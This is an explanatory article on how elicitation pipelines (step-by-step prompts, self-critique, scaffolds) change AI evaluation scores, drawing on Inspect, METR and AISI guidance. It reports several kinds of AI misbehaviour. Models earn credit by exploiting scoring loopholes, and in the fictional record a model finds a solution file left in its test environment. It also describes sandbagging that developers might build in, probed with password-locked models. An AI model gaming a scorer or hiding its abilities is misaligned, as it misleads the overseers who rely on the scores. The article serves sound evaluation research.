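# Elicitation pipelines in AI evaluations: how step-by-step prompts, self-critique and multi-step solvers change measured capability

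## How an evaluation pipeline turns a question into a score

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator collects questions or tasks, gets the model to answer them, marks the answers and averages the marks into a score. Companies use these scores to compare models. Governments and safety researchers use them to judge whether a model could, for instance, help someone break into a computer network.

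A model being evaluated rarely receives only the question. The evaluation software may also prompt it to reason step by step or criticise its own draft, give it tools, or call it many times and keep one answer. A *solver* is a component that changes the prompt, calls the model, or does both, and a *pipeline* is the full sequence of solvers. Building a good pipeline is part of *elicitation*, the work of getting a trained model to perform as well as it can on a task.

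Pipelines can change scores substantially. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by acting in them. It tested the same model on the same benchmark with two different pieces of surrounding software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

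### Dataset, solver and scorer

Inspect is an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations. The UK government's AI Security Institute released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. The institute's current guide, *Inspect*, lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The framework's terms are convenient for describing the parts of a pipeline.

An evaluation in Inspect is a *task* with three parts. The *dataset* is usually a table in which each row, or sample, has an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for the grader). One or more *solvers* produce an answer to each input. The *scorer* compares the final answer with the target and assigns a mark, and a metric such as accuracy combines the marks into one number.

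The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* page defines a solver as a function that takes a task state, transforms it and returns it. The *task state* is a record that mainly holds the messages in the conversation so far and the current output. Some solvers only edit the messages. Others call the model, append its reply to the messages and store that reply as the output. Because every solver takes and returns a task state, an evaluator can chain solvers together or replace one without changing the others.

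In symbols, let $M$ be the model, $P$ the pipeline, $S$ the scorer, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ the input and target of sample $i$. With accuracy as the metric, the score on $N$ samples is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S\big(P(M, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $S$ gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. People tend to quote the result as a fact about $M$. But $P$ and $S$ are in there too, and changing either can change the score while the model stays exactly as it was.

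### One question, step by step

An earlier front page of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* introduced the framework with an evaluation modelled on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one sample, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah then moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is "Where will Hannah look for the sweater?" and the target is "pantry".

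Hannah moved the sweater herself, so her belief about its location is true, and a model that just names the sweater's last location is marked correct. The question doesn't really test false belief, as it would if it asked where *Noah* will look (he should look in the bucket). The other sample on that page asks where some boots were at the beginning of a story, which tests memory. Better elicitation can't fix either question, because a pipeline only affects how well a model answers the question it is given.

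The sample still shows the mechanics well. The evaluation chains three solvers, `chain_of_thought()`, `generate()` and `self_critique()`, and hands the result to a scorer, `model_graded_fact()`.

At the start, the task state contains one message, the question about Hannah, and no output. `chain_of_thought()` rewrites the message to ask for a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer, and for the final answer on a line by itself. The model isn't called until `generate()` sends it the rewritten message, appends the reply and stores it as the output. Suppose the reply works through who was where and ends with "pantry".

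`self_critique()` then makes two calls. The first goes to a critic, which is the evaluated model by default. The critic's prompt contains the original question, the draft and a request to criticise the draft, and the evaluator can replace its wording. This call is separate from the main conversation, so the critic doesn't receive the message list. The solver then adds a user message to the list with the question, the draft, the critique and a request for an improved answer, and calls the evaluated model again with the whole list. The reply replaces the draft as the output.

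| Step | Model calls so far | Messages in the list | Current output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | Question | None |
| `chain_of_thought()` | 0 | Question with reasoning instruction | None |
| `generate()` | 1 | Question with reasoning instruction; draft | Draft |
| `self_critique()`: critic replies | 2 | Same as the row above | Draft |
| `self_critique()`: critique goes into the list | 2 | Question with reasoning instruction; draft; request to improve, with critique | Draft |
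| `self_critique()`: model revises | 3 | All of the above; revised answer | Revised answer |
| `model_graded_fact()` | 4 | Unchanged | Revised answer, now with a grade |

The scorer makes the fourth call. It sends a grader model the original question, the revised answer and the target, with instructions to finish with `GRADE: C` for correct or `GRADE: I` for incorrect. Inspect extracts the last such grade. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* page lists several ways to choose a grader, and if the evaluator uses none of them, the model under evaluation does the grading. With the default settings, the same model therefore drafts, criticises, revises and grades the answer. The scorer grades only the revised answer, so if the draft ended with "pantry" and the revision changed that to "bucket", the sample should count as wrong.

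`generate()` alone would have answered the question in one call, and Inspect uses it by default when an evaluator names no solver. The chain needs three calls because the critique requires a draft and the revision requires the critique. An evaluator could try to put all three steps in one prompt ("answer, then check your answer, then correct it"), but separate calls make it possible to give the critic a clean prompt or use a different model as the critic.

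The three calls also process more text than their number suggests. A single call processes the question once and the answer once. Counting both input and output, but not the templates' own wording, the three calls together process the question and the draft four times each, the critique twice and the revision once.

The Institute has since replaced this example. The current guide opens with short factual questions that the model answers in a single `generate()` call, and with a hacking exercise in which the model searches a sandboxed computer for hidden text. The exercise uses a *scaffold*, software that runs the model in a loop with tools. The framework still includes `self_critique()`, with the same code.

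### Terms for what a score shows and misses

*Measured capability* is the score a model gets under one stated pipeline, budget and scoring rule. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule, using ARC Prize's standard software at a cost of about $26,000.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score and the score the same model would get with better elicitation. If preserving Astra's reasoning counts as better elicitation, the gap under the standard software was at least 37.2 percentage points. Evaluators usually don't know how big the gap is, because they seldom have a score from better elicitation to compare with.

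A *hidden capability* is an ability the model already has but does not show under the pipeline used. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest context when a conversation grew long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised the old context, the score tripled without retraining.

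A *reasoning model* is trained to produce a chain of thought before answering, without being asked. Sol is a reasoning model, since OpenAI trains its models to write private reasoning messages before they reply or call a tool. `chain_of_thought()` prompts such a model for reasoning it would produce anyway.

An *artefact* is a change in score caused by format, parsing, grading or a bug, with no change in the ability being measured. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers marks a correct reply as wrong.

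### Five readings of a higher score

If a score rises after an evaluator adds a solver, the pipeline may have revealed an ability, used more computation, supplied help, or introduced or removed an artefact. The rise may also be due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra is a fairly good example of better software revealing ability a model already had. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the run that scored 62.7%, so extra spending doesn't explain the difference. Dollars are an imperfect measure of computation, though, particularly when the software lets a model reuse earlier work. The better software preserved the model's own reasoning, and ARC Prize's description of it doesn't include giving the model any answers. When OpenAI published its results for Sol, ARC Prize responded that official scores use one standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons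 fair. That is a reasonable way to compare models on a leaderboard, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that Sol could do more than the 7.8% score suggested.

More computation can raise a score without a new solver. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects results for the same model at different reasoning levels, and performance typically climbs with reasoning time and then flattens out. Inspect lets an evaluator run the same comparison, at low and high reasoning effort, with one command. The model does answer more questions correctly when it uses more computation. The critique step in Hannah's pipeline also added two model calls, so its gain may come from the extra computation rather than from the critique. Using those calls for something simpler might have worked just as well.

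Help from the pipeline is easy to overlook because it often looks like a convenience. In Inspect's hacking exercise, the setting `attempts=3` lets the model try again if its first submission is wrong. Telling the model that it was wrong gives it *oracle feedback*, which is information about correctness that comes from the answer key. Outside a test, there may be no answer key. The same guide has a tutorial solver that makes the help explicit. If the model replies `NEED_HINT`, the solver fetches a hint stored with the question and adds it to the conversation. If an evaluator assigns a stronger model as the critic in `self_critique()`, the score reflects the work of both models, even if the results name only one.

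A higher score can look like better reasoning when only the format of the answers has changed. `chain_of_thought()` tells the model to put its final answer on its own line, which the UK AI Security Institute says makes scoring easier. Two of the scorers on the Institute's *Scorers* page, `answer()` and `pattern()`, mark a reply incorrect if it lacks the required format. If a model gets the answers right but puts them in the middle of sentences, a reasoning instruction that also produces the right layout will raise its score, even if the reasoning contributes nothing.

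Scorers have ordinary bugs too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* for 6 October 2026 records a fix to two scorers that had awarded perfect marks whenever the target became an empty string after clean-up. Missing grades are a subtler problem. Under the institute's *Scoring Policy*, a sample drops out of the average if Inspect can't extract a grade from the grader's reply. If 60 answers out of 100 are right, 30 are wrong and 10 have unreadable grades, the reported accuracy is 60 out of 90, or 67%. A pipeline whose answers to hard questions lead to unreadable grades could look better as a result.

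Chance also affects the score. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same pipeline can score differently on two runs. The grader often runs with a non-zero temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and no fixed seed, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that grades for borderline answers can then change from run to run. The score also varies with the choice of questions. For a model that gets 70% right in the long run, the standard error on 100 independent questions is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100}$, or about 4.6 percentage points, so a four-point improvement on a test that size could easily be due to chance.

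These readings can all be partly true at once. Suppose the theory-of-mind evaluation scores 70% with `generate()` alone and 76% with the full chain. Between the two runs, the evaluator has changed the instructions, the layout of the answer and the number of calls, and may have added a second model as critic. The six-point gain could combine hidden capability, extra computation, outside help, a formatting effect and luck, and how much each contributed can't be worked out from the two scores alone.

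## Deciding what the score should stand for and what to report

Before writing any prompts, an evaluator has to decide whether the score should describe the model's default behaviour, the results ordinary users get, or the results a skilled and well-funded person could get. A pipeline that measures one of these well usually measures the others badly.

### One model, three questions

A fictional evaluation contains 200 small open-source web applications, each with one security flaw. The model has to supply an input that triggers the flaw, and the scorer runs that input against the application to check whether it works. Three organisations want results for the same model.

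If a software company plans to let the model review its code automatically and wants to know how often it will catch a flaw, the pipeline should copy the product the company will use, with the same standing instructions, the default reasoning effort and one call per application. If the evaluator added a clever prompt, the score would apply to a different product.

A bank wants to know how much help its programmers will get from the model in a chat window. Programmers ask follow-up questions, paste in error messages and phrase the same request in different ways. The evaluator needs prompts from real programmers and a way to simulate the follow-ups, and should average the scores across the prompts instead of picking the best prompt.

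A government agency wants to know whether a criminal group with money and expertise could use the model to attack applications like these. The evaluator should tune the prompts, choose the strongest scaffold and pay for long runs. If the group could get round the model's safeguards, the evaluator should switch them off. It is also fair to allow several attempts per application, with feedback on each one, because these attackers can install their own copy of an open-source application and see whether an input works, without needing the answer key.

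Suppose the three scores are 22%, 35% and 61%. All of them can be correct, but if the agency relied on the 22%, it would badly underestimate the risk, and if the company relied on the 61%, it would end up with a reviewer that misses nearly four in five flaws.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, takes a similar view. Its *Best Practice* (2026) defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to the level relevant to the question, which isn't always the upper limit. The network recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. Whether to use the same prompts depends on the purpose, because a poorly suited prompt shows little about what a model could do with a good one.

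### When a score is a lower bound

The agency's score has a special property. Let $s(P)$ be the score the model would average under pipeline $P$ over very many runs, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of pipelines that the criminal group could build and afford. For any pipeline $P$ in that set,

$$s(P) \le \max_{P' \in \mathcal{A}} s(P')$$

The right-hand side is the best the group could do. The evaluator has tried only a few pipelines, and the group may find a better one, so the evaluator's score is a lower bound on what the group could achieve. The difference between the two sides is the elicitation gap.

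This only works if the group could build $P$ and the marks are right. It fails if the evaluator gives the model hints the group wouldn't have, uses questions whose answers the model memorised in training, or uses a scorer that accepts wrong answers. Choosing the highest of many scores on the same test questions also inflates the result, and any measured score can exceed $s(P)$ by luck.

A high score therefore supports a stronger conclusion than a low one. A score of 61% is good evidence that the group could exploit many applications like these, but a score of 5% would be weak evidence that it couldn't, particularly if the evaluator had spent only an afternoon on the prompts. The software company's score estimates how well one fixed product works, so it isn't a lower bound and can be too high or too low. Extra elicitation would make it less accurate.

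Safety decisions often depend on showing that a model is *below* some dangerous level, which a lower bound can't do by itself. In a 2024 example protocol from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, the evaluator raises the measured score to allow for later elicitation and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. Suppose a model scores 40%, the threshold is 50%, and a few months of further work could plausibly add 15 points. The evaluator should then treat the model as above the threshold. How much to add is a judgement, and people with a stake in the result will argue about it.

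The protocol also sets the minimum computing budget for a task at twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. If a safety argument needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, but the confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator either runs the tasks again (with a correction for stopping when the result looks good) or treats the model as above the threshold.

### METR's elicitation guidelines

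The protocol comes with guidelines on elicitation, also from 2024, that suit the agency's kind of question. Under these guidelines, a score should represent what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work on its prompts, tools and training. METR gives three reasons for not just testing the model as it is. Someone may modify the model, especially if it is stolen or its developer publishes it. Even if nobody can modify it, many users will try many different prompts. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test, which is harder to get away with when the evaluator is trying to make the model succeed.

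The evaluator starts with basic elicitation. This includes at least some fine-tuning (further training on examples) so that the model follows instructions and uses tools, and a scaffold that lets it reason step by step, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the best-performing one. A new model that handles these basics noticeably worse than its predecessors needs more work before testing.

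Next, the evaluator runs the model on a *development set*, tasks reserved for tuning, and works out why it fails. The guidelines divide failures into three types and treat each differently on the *test set*, the separate tasks that produce the reported score.

| Type of failure | Example | During tuning | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
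| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a serious attempt to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Try to fix it, or decide to patch it wherever it occurs | Patch it if that was the decision; otherwise leave it |

A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on practically any task. If instructions are missing, for example, anyone who seriously wanted to use the model would notice and restore them, so counting the failure against the model would understate what it can do. Muddled technical reasoning has no known quick fix, so it counts as a real failure. With a trade-off, a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. Telling the model to check less would save its budget on long tasks but might cause mistakes on short ones. The step-by-step instructions slightly blur the distinction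 between spurious and real failures, because they also let the evaluator choose during tuning to patch a real failure in both sets of tasks.

Some failures in the model's behaviour are also spurious, such as refusing on ethical grounds or waiting for a human to approve the next step. The guidelines give three signs of a spurious failure: an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and it recurs in mostly the same direction. Always assuming that a person will finish the job fits this description, but sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating the cost of an approach is a real failure because the errors have no consistent direction.

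Tuning continues until the evaluator has dealt with every spurious failure and all other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, addressing the five most important causes is enough. A third party can later read the transcripts of the failed test runs and check that the evaluator was allowed to leave each failure unfixed.

Counting a spurious failure as a success is the most doubtful option in the guidelines. A model that refuses to write an attack program hasn't shown that it could write one. If evaluators give credit for many such runs, the score may overstate what the model can do and no longer be a lower bound. Fixing the problem and running the task again takes more work, but it produces an actual result.

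The evaluator also looks for warning signs. If six runs of a task with a ten-point scale score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, while occasional success on very hard ones may mean that the model can pass them with a lucky guess. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has fitted the pipeline too closely to the development tasks. If the score drops significantly after researchers exclude or repeat runs, the guidelines treat this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

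Evaluators have less freedom to discard successes. They may change and rerun a suspicious task only if it has a clear bug or a new trial with people shows that it is much easier than they thought. To exclude a task for memorisation, they need specific evidence, such as long verbatim passages from a published solution, and not just an unusually good result. Without these rules, a developer that wanted a low score could discard inconvenient successes.

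The guidelines also recommend trying the whole procedure on a reference model to check that the score is reasonable. An optional check uses a password-locked model, which performs at its full ability only when the prompt contains a particular string.

At the end, the evaluators explain why the model fell short on each test run that didn't get the best possible score. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe any safety margin they used is large enough. The first declaration means only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain. The evaluators don't have to rule out that, if another team tried a hundred strategies, one of them might produce such a gain within a week. METR suggests testing this declaration afterwards by asking another team to beat the score.

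When METR published the guidelines, it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as expected.

### What METR does now

METR still uses much of this approach. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, describes how the organisation measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. Staff first elicit the model's capabilities on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The description doesn't mention fine-tuning, which the 2024 guidelines treated as part of basic elicitation.

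After the runs, METR staff check whether the model had enough tokens (the units of text it processes) and whether it got credit by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people flag others by hand, and several reviewers settle the final marks. This takes more work than one would expect from the short passage on false successes in the 2024 guidelines. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the organisation switched from its own software to Inspect in January 2026 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with the new set-up and a larger set of tasks. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

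One of METR's checks came close to testing the declaration that no easy improvement exists. Readers had doubted whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds could match Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares them on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and finds no statistically significant difference for either model. The transcripts also contain typical spurious failures. The scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs. GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering to do more work for a user who didn't exist. The researcher thought that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might improve performance moderately. Newer models have since overtaken the two tested, and the comparison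 provides little evidence about scaffolds that nobody has tried.

The time-horizon measurements have also begun to run out of difficult tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR can also base its judgements on more than scores. When it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, it based its main conclusion on strong performance on one task and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview. According to the published summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it.

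### Official guidance

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own elicitation protocol in July 2025 to make its teams' experiments easier to compare and reproduce. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as a checklist. For experimental design, researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into the tuning. They also report techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't waste time on them.

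The rest of the checklist is about elicitation itself. Researchers fix egregious failures, make sure that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that could improve its performance, including chain of thought. The institute treats the more intuitive parts as norms that will change with experience. It takes this trouble because the effect can be large, citing research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would.

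The institute also uses elicitation to represent attackers who differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computation they can pay for. An evaluator can use these differences to decide which pipelines belong in the set $\mathcal{A}$. A novice who knows little chemistry can't write an expert's prompts or recognise a subtly wrong answer, so a pipeline that depends on either would overstate what that person could do.

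NAAIMES recommends dividing the questions into an exploratory set of perhaps two to five for trying things out by hand, a tuning set of 70–80%, and an evaluation set of 20–30% that nobody looks at until tuning is over. It calls failing to separate tuning data from final data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and on a small benchmark they can leave too few questions for a precise final score. With 100 questions, a 25% evaluation set has only 25. For a model that gets 70% right in the long run, the standard error is then about 9 percentage points, twice as large as with all 100. An evaluator with few questions may do better to tune less and keep more for the final score.

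The network's advice is voluntary, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets requirements for developers who sign it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. NAAIMES notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the score reflects the ability in question and not a fault in the test. External validity means the result carries over to conditions outside the test, and reproducibility means someone else can get the same result.

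Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility all depend on the pipeline. A scorer that rejects correct answers because of a stray space damages internal validity. A score from a single bare prompt has poor external validity for a question about well-funded attackers, who would use much more elicitation than that. Nobody can reproduce a score without knowing the prompts, settings and tools that produced it.

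### What researchers leave out

Published research often omits this information. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large catalogue of scholarly work for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. A language model extracted the details from each title and abstract, and two people coded a sample as a check. Gringras and Salahshoor could also analyse the full text of 4,766 papers.

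In the September 2026 version of the audit, researchers gave the date of their evaluation in only 18.4% of full texts. When they tested a model capable of reasoning, they disclosed in 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts whether reasoning was on. They reported every applicable setting in 36 of 3,052 papers, or about 1%. These omissions can make a result very hard to interpret, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed two settings.

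The audit's main finding is that the median paper's strongest model was 10.45 points behind the best model publicly available at the time of the evaluation. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

This gap is positive under every assumption about when models were tested, but its size depends heavily on which one is used. Most papers gave no evaluation date, so the audit generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Assuming a delay of a year for the undated papers gives a similar figure, 3.83, and assuming no delay gives 14.84. The true delay may therefore be longer than 180 days and the true gap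 smaller than the headline figure, although researchers who report their dates may also choose newer models.

A paper that tests a model far behind the frontier can still be entirely right about that model. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any evaluations, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with a newer model or a better pipeline. Failing to report a setting also doesn't prove that the setting was bad. Some researchers probably switched reasoning on and forgot to mention it, while others could describe a poor prompt in full and pass the audit.

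The clearer problem is how people generalise from these papers. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts present their conclusions as findings about "AI" in general. If a researcher tests a small model with one bare prompt and concludes that AI can't diagnose patients, a doctor who reads only the abstract can't tell how narrow the test was.

The audit also illustrates how much several weak settings together could lower a score. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and applies nine downgrades, ending at 9.9%. This is weak evidence about pipelines because six of the nine steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also switch to an older model.

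### A record to publish

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. They regard three items as essential: the exact model version, the kind of capability the researcher claims to measure, and whether reasoning was on. In a separate specification, they instead list the version and the evaluation date as essential, and they haven't yet reconciled the two lists. An evaluator can easily report all four items.

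The checklist omits some details that matter for elicitation, such as how many configurations the evaluator tried. NAAIMES recommends recording the configurations tried and the reason for the final choice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds the purpose of the test, the kind of user it represents, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest. It also advises evaluators to withhold details that would help attackers or let future models train on the test.

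The record below applies this advice to the government agency's fictional evaluation. All its details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Could a skilled criminal group use this model to exploit flaws in open-source web applications? |
| Model and access | Model X, version of 1 October 2026, through the developer's own interface |
| Evaluation dates | 3–14 November 2026 |
| Safeguards | Off, by arrangement with the developer |
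| Reasoning and sampling | Reasoning on, high effort; temperature 1.0 |
| Pipeline | One model in a loop with a command line and no internet access; it summarises its notes when the context fills up; full prompts available to approved researchers |
| Budget | $200 per run, twice the cost of an expert's labour; 9 of 280 runs reached the limit |
| Attempts and feedback | Five separate runs per application; the model can test inputs on its own copy; nothing from the answer key |
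| Data | 200 unpublished applications: 4 exploratory, 140 for tuning, 56 for the final score |
| Tuning | 11 configurations tried; the final one scored highest on the tuning set, at 50% |
| Scorer | A program runs the submitted input; staff checked 30 results by hand |
| Repairs during the final test | 6 runs crashed and staff repeated them; no failures counted as successes |
| Red flags | In 2 runs the model found a solution file left in the test environment; staff marked both as failures |
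| Success per run | 45% (95% confidence interval 34–56%) |
| Applications solved at least once in five runs | 34 of 56, or 61% (95% confidence interval 48–72%) |
| Baseline | 22% per run on the same 56 applications, with the developer's default product settings |
| Known limits | No fine-tuning; no comparison with human experts |
| Interests | The developer provided free access and checked the report for confidential information |
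| Withheld | The applications and the most effective attack prompts |

The 61% is the relevant figure for a group that can make five attempts and check each one. The 45% is the rate for a single attempt, so it is the fair one to compare with the 22% baseline, which is also a rate per run. The entry on fine-tuning matters if someone might steal the model itself. Thieves could use the same pipeline and then train the model further, so the 61% would be a lower bound for them too, and probably a looser one.

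## Adding an instruction to reason step by step

The easiest way to change a pipeline is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Let's think step by step". In 2022, that sentence could greatly improve a model's answers to arithmetic problems. It does much less for most current models, which reason step by step without being told to. The setting that controls this built-in reasoning usually matters more than the added sentence.

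### Why written steps can raise accuracy

A language model writes one token at a time. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can compute before it produces a token. This limit is the same for hard and easy questions. But each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so later passes through the layers can build on results from earlier ones.

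A puzzle has five numbered cups, with a ball under cup 1. Someone swaps the contents of cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, 1 and 2, 4 and 2, and finally 2 and 5. Where is the ball?

If the model has to answer immediately, its first token must be "5", and its layers have to work out the combined effect of all five swaps before then. Some layers could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs and later layers could combine the pairs, rather than taking the swaps one at a time. This takes three rounds for five swaps and ten for 1,000. But a long enough list needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers can carry out.

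If the model is allowed to write out its steps, it can record the ball's position after each swap, as in "3, 4, 4, 2, 5". Each position depends only on the previous position and one swap. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 steps, and the last step is no harder than the first. But mistakes carry forward. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 1,000 right only 37% of the time.

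Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much the number of steps matters. Let $n$ be the length of the input, $t(n)$ the number of tokens the model writes before answering, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. For a slightly idealised transformer,

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

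The left-hand side means that a transformer with $t(n)$ written steps can solve any problem that a simple computer (formally, a Turing machine) can solve in about $t(n)$ operations. The right-hand side means that the transformer can't solve problems that need more than about $t(n) + \log n$ units of memory.

The cup puzzle belongs to a family in which something is always in one of a few states and each new piece of input changes the state by a fixed rule. A transformer can solve every puzzle in this family, however long, if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. It can't do this without writing steps, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add very little to what the transformer can solve.

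Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved related results in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They also trained transformers on one task that a computer can easily split into parallel parts and three that appear to require one step after another, such as finding the net effect of a series of shuffles. On those three tasks, transformers that wrote out steps succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers, while those that didn't needed a huge number of layers or failed completely.

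These theorems describe what a transformer with ideal weights could compute as inputs grow longer. A trained model may not have learned the right procedure, and most benchmark questions are short. Still, the theorems give a reason to expect step-by-step reasoning to help most on problems with many calculations that depend on earlier results, and to help little on questions that only require recalling a fact.

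### Extra tokens without useful words

A chain of thought also gives a model more tokens to compute with, whatever the words are. To separate this effect from the effect of the reasoning's content, researchers replace the written steps with meaningless *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list sum to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. It answered perfectly when it had dots between the question and the answer, and did poorly without them. But it learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions whose steps could be computed in parallel. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler like this.

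Some newer models benefit from filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, it got 45% right without filler and 51% with it.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains on short chains of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. For sums of two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 rose only from 21% to 24%. The filler had to come after the question, presumably because a model can't work on a question it hasn't read.

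Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. When DeepSeek V3 was given filler dots, its intermediate results were spread across the dot positions and appeared in the same order across layers as when it answered immediately. When it wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. They then copied the model's internal state at the dots from one question to another with a different intermediate value. This changed the answer to the second question 35% of the time, so the model was using what it had computed at the dots.

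Filler, such as a string of dots, gives a model more room for parallel work but can't carry a finished result back to the first layer. In the cup puzzle, dots could help the model combine more swaps at once, but only a written "4" gives it the ball's position as a new starting point. To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, an evaluator can add a run that replaces the reasoning with filler of similar length. If filler produces the same gain, the content of the steps probably contributed little.

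### What the instruction did for older models

Wei and colleagues (2022) popularised chain-of-thought prompting by giving models a few worked examples that included the reasoning. Kojima and colleagues (2022) then found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could elicit such reasoning without examples. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wei and colleagues' results as showing that the technique helped only models with about 100 billion parameters and hurt most models with fewer than 10 billion. These early results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have trained later models to write out their reasoning.

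*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of model performance with and without step-by-step prompts from 110 papers. The prompts raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as following an algorithm), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other kinds of task, average accuracy was 56.8% with the prompts and 56.1% without them.

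Their own tests, on 20 datasets and 14 models, had similar results. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by up to 41.6 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. It made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension.

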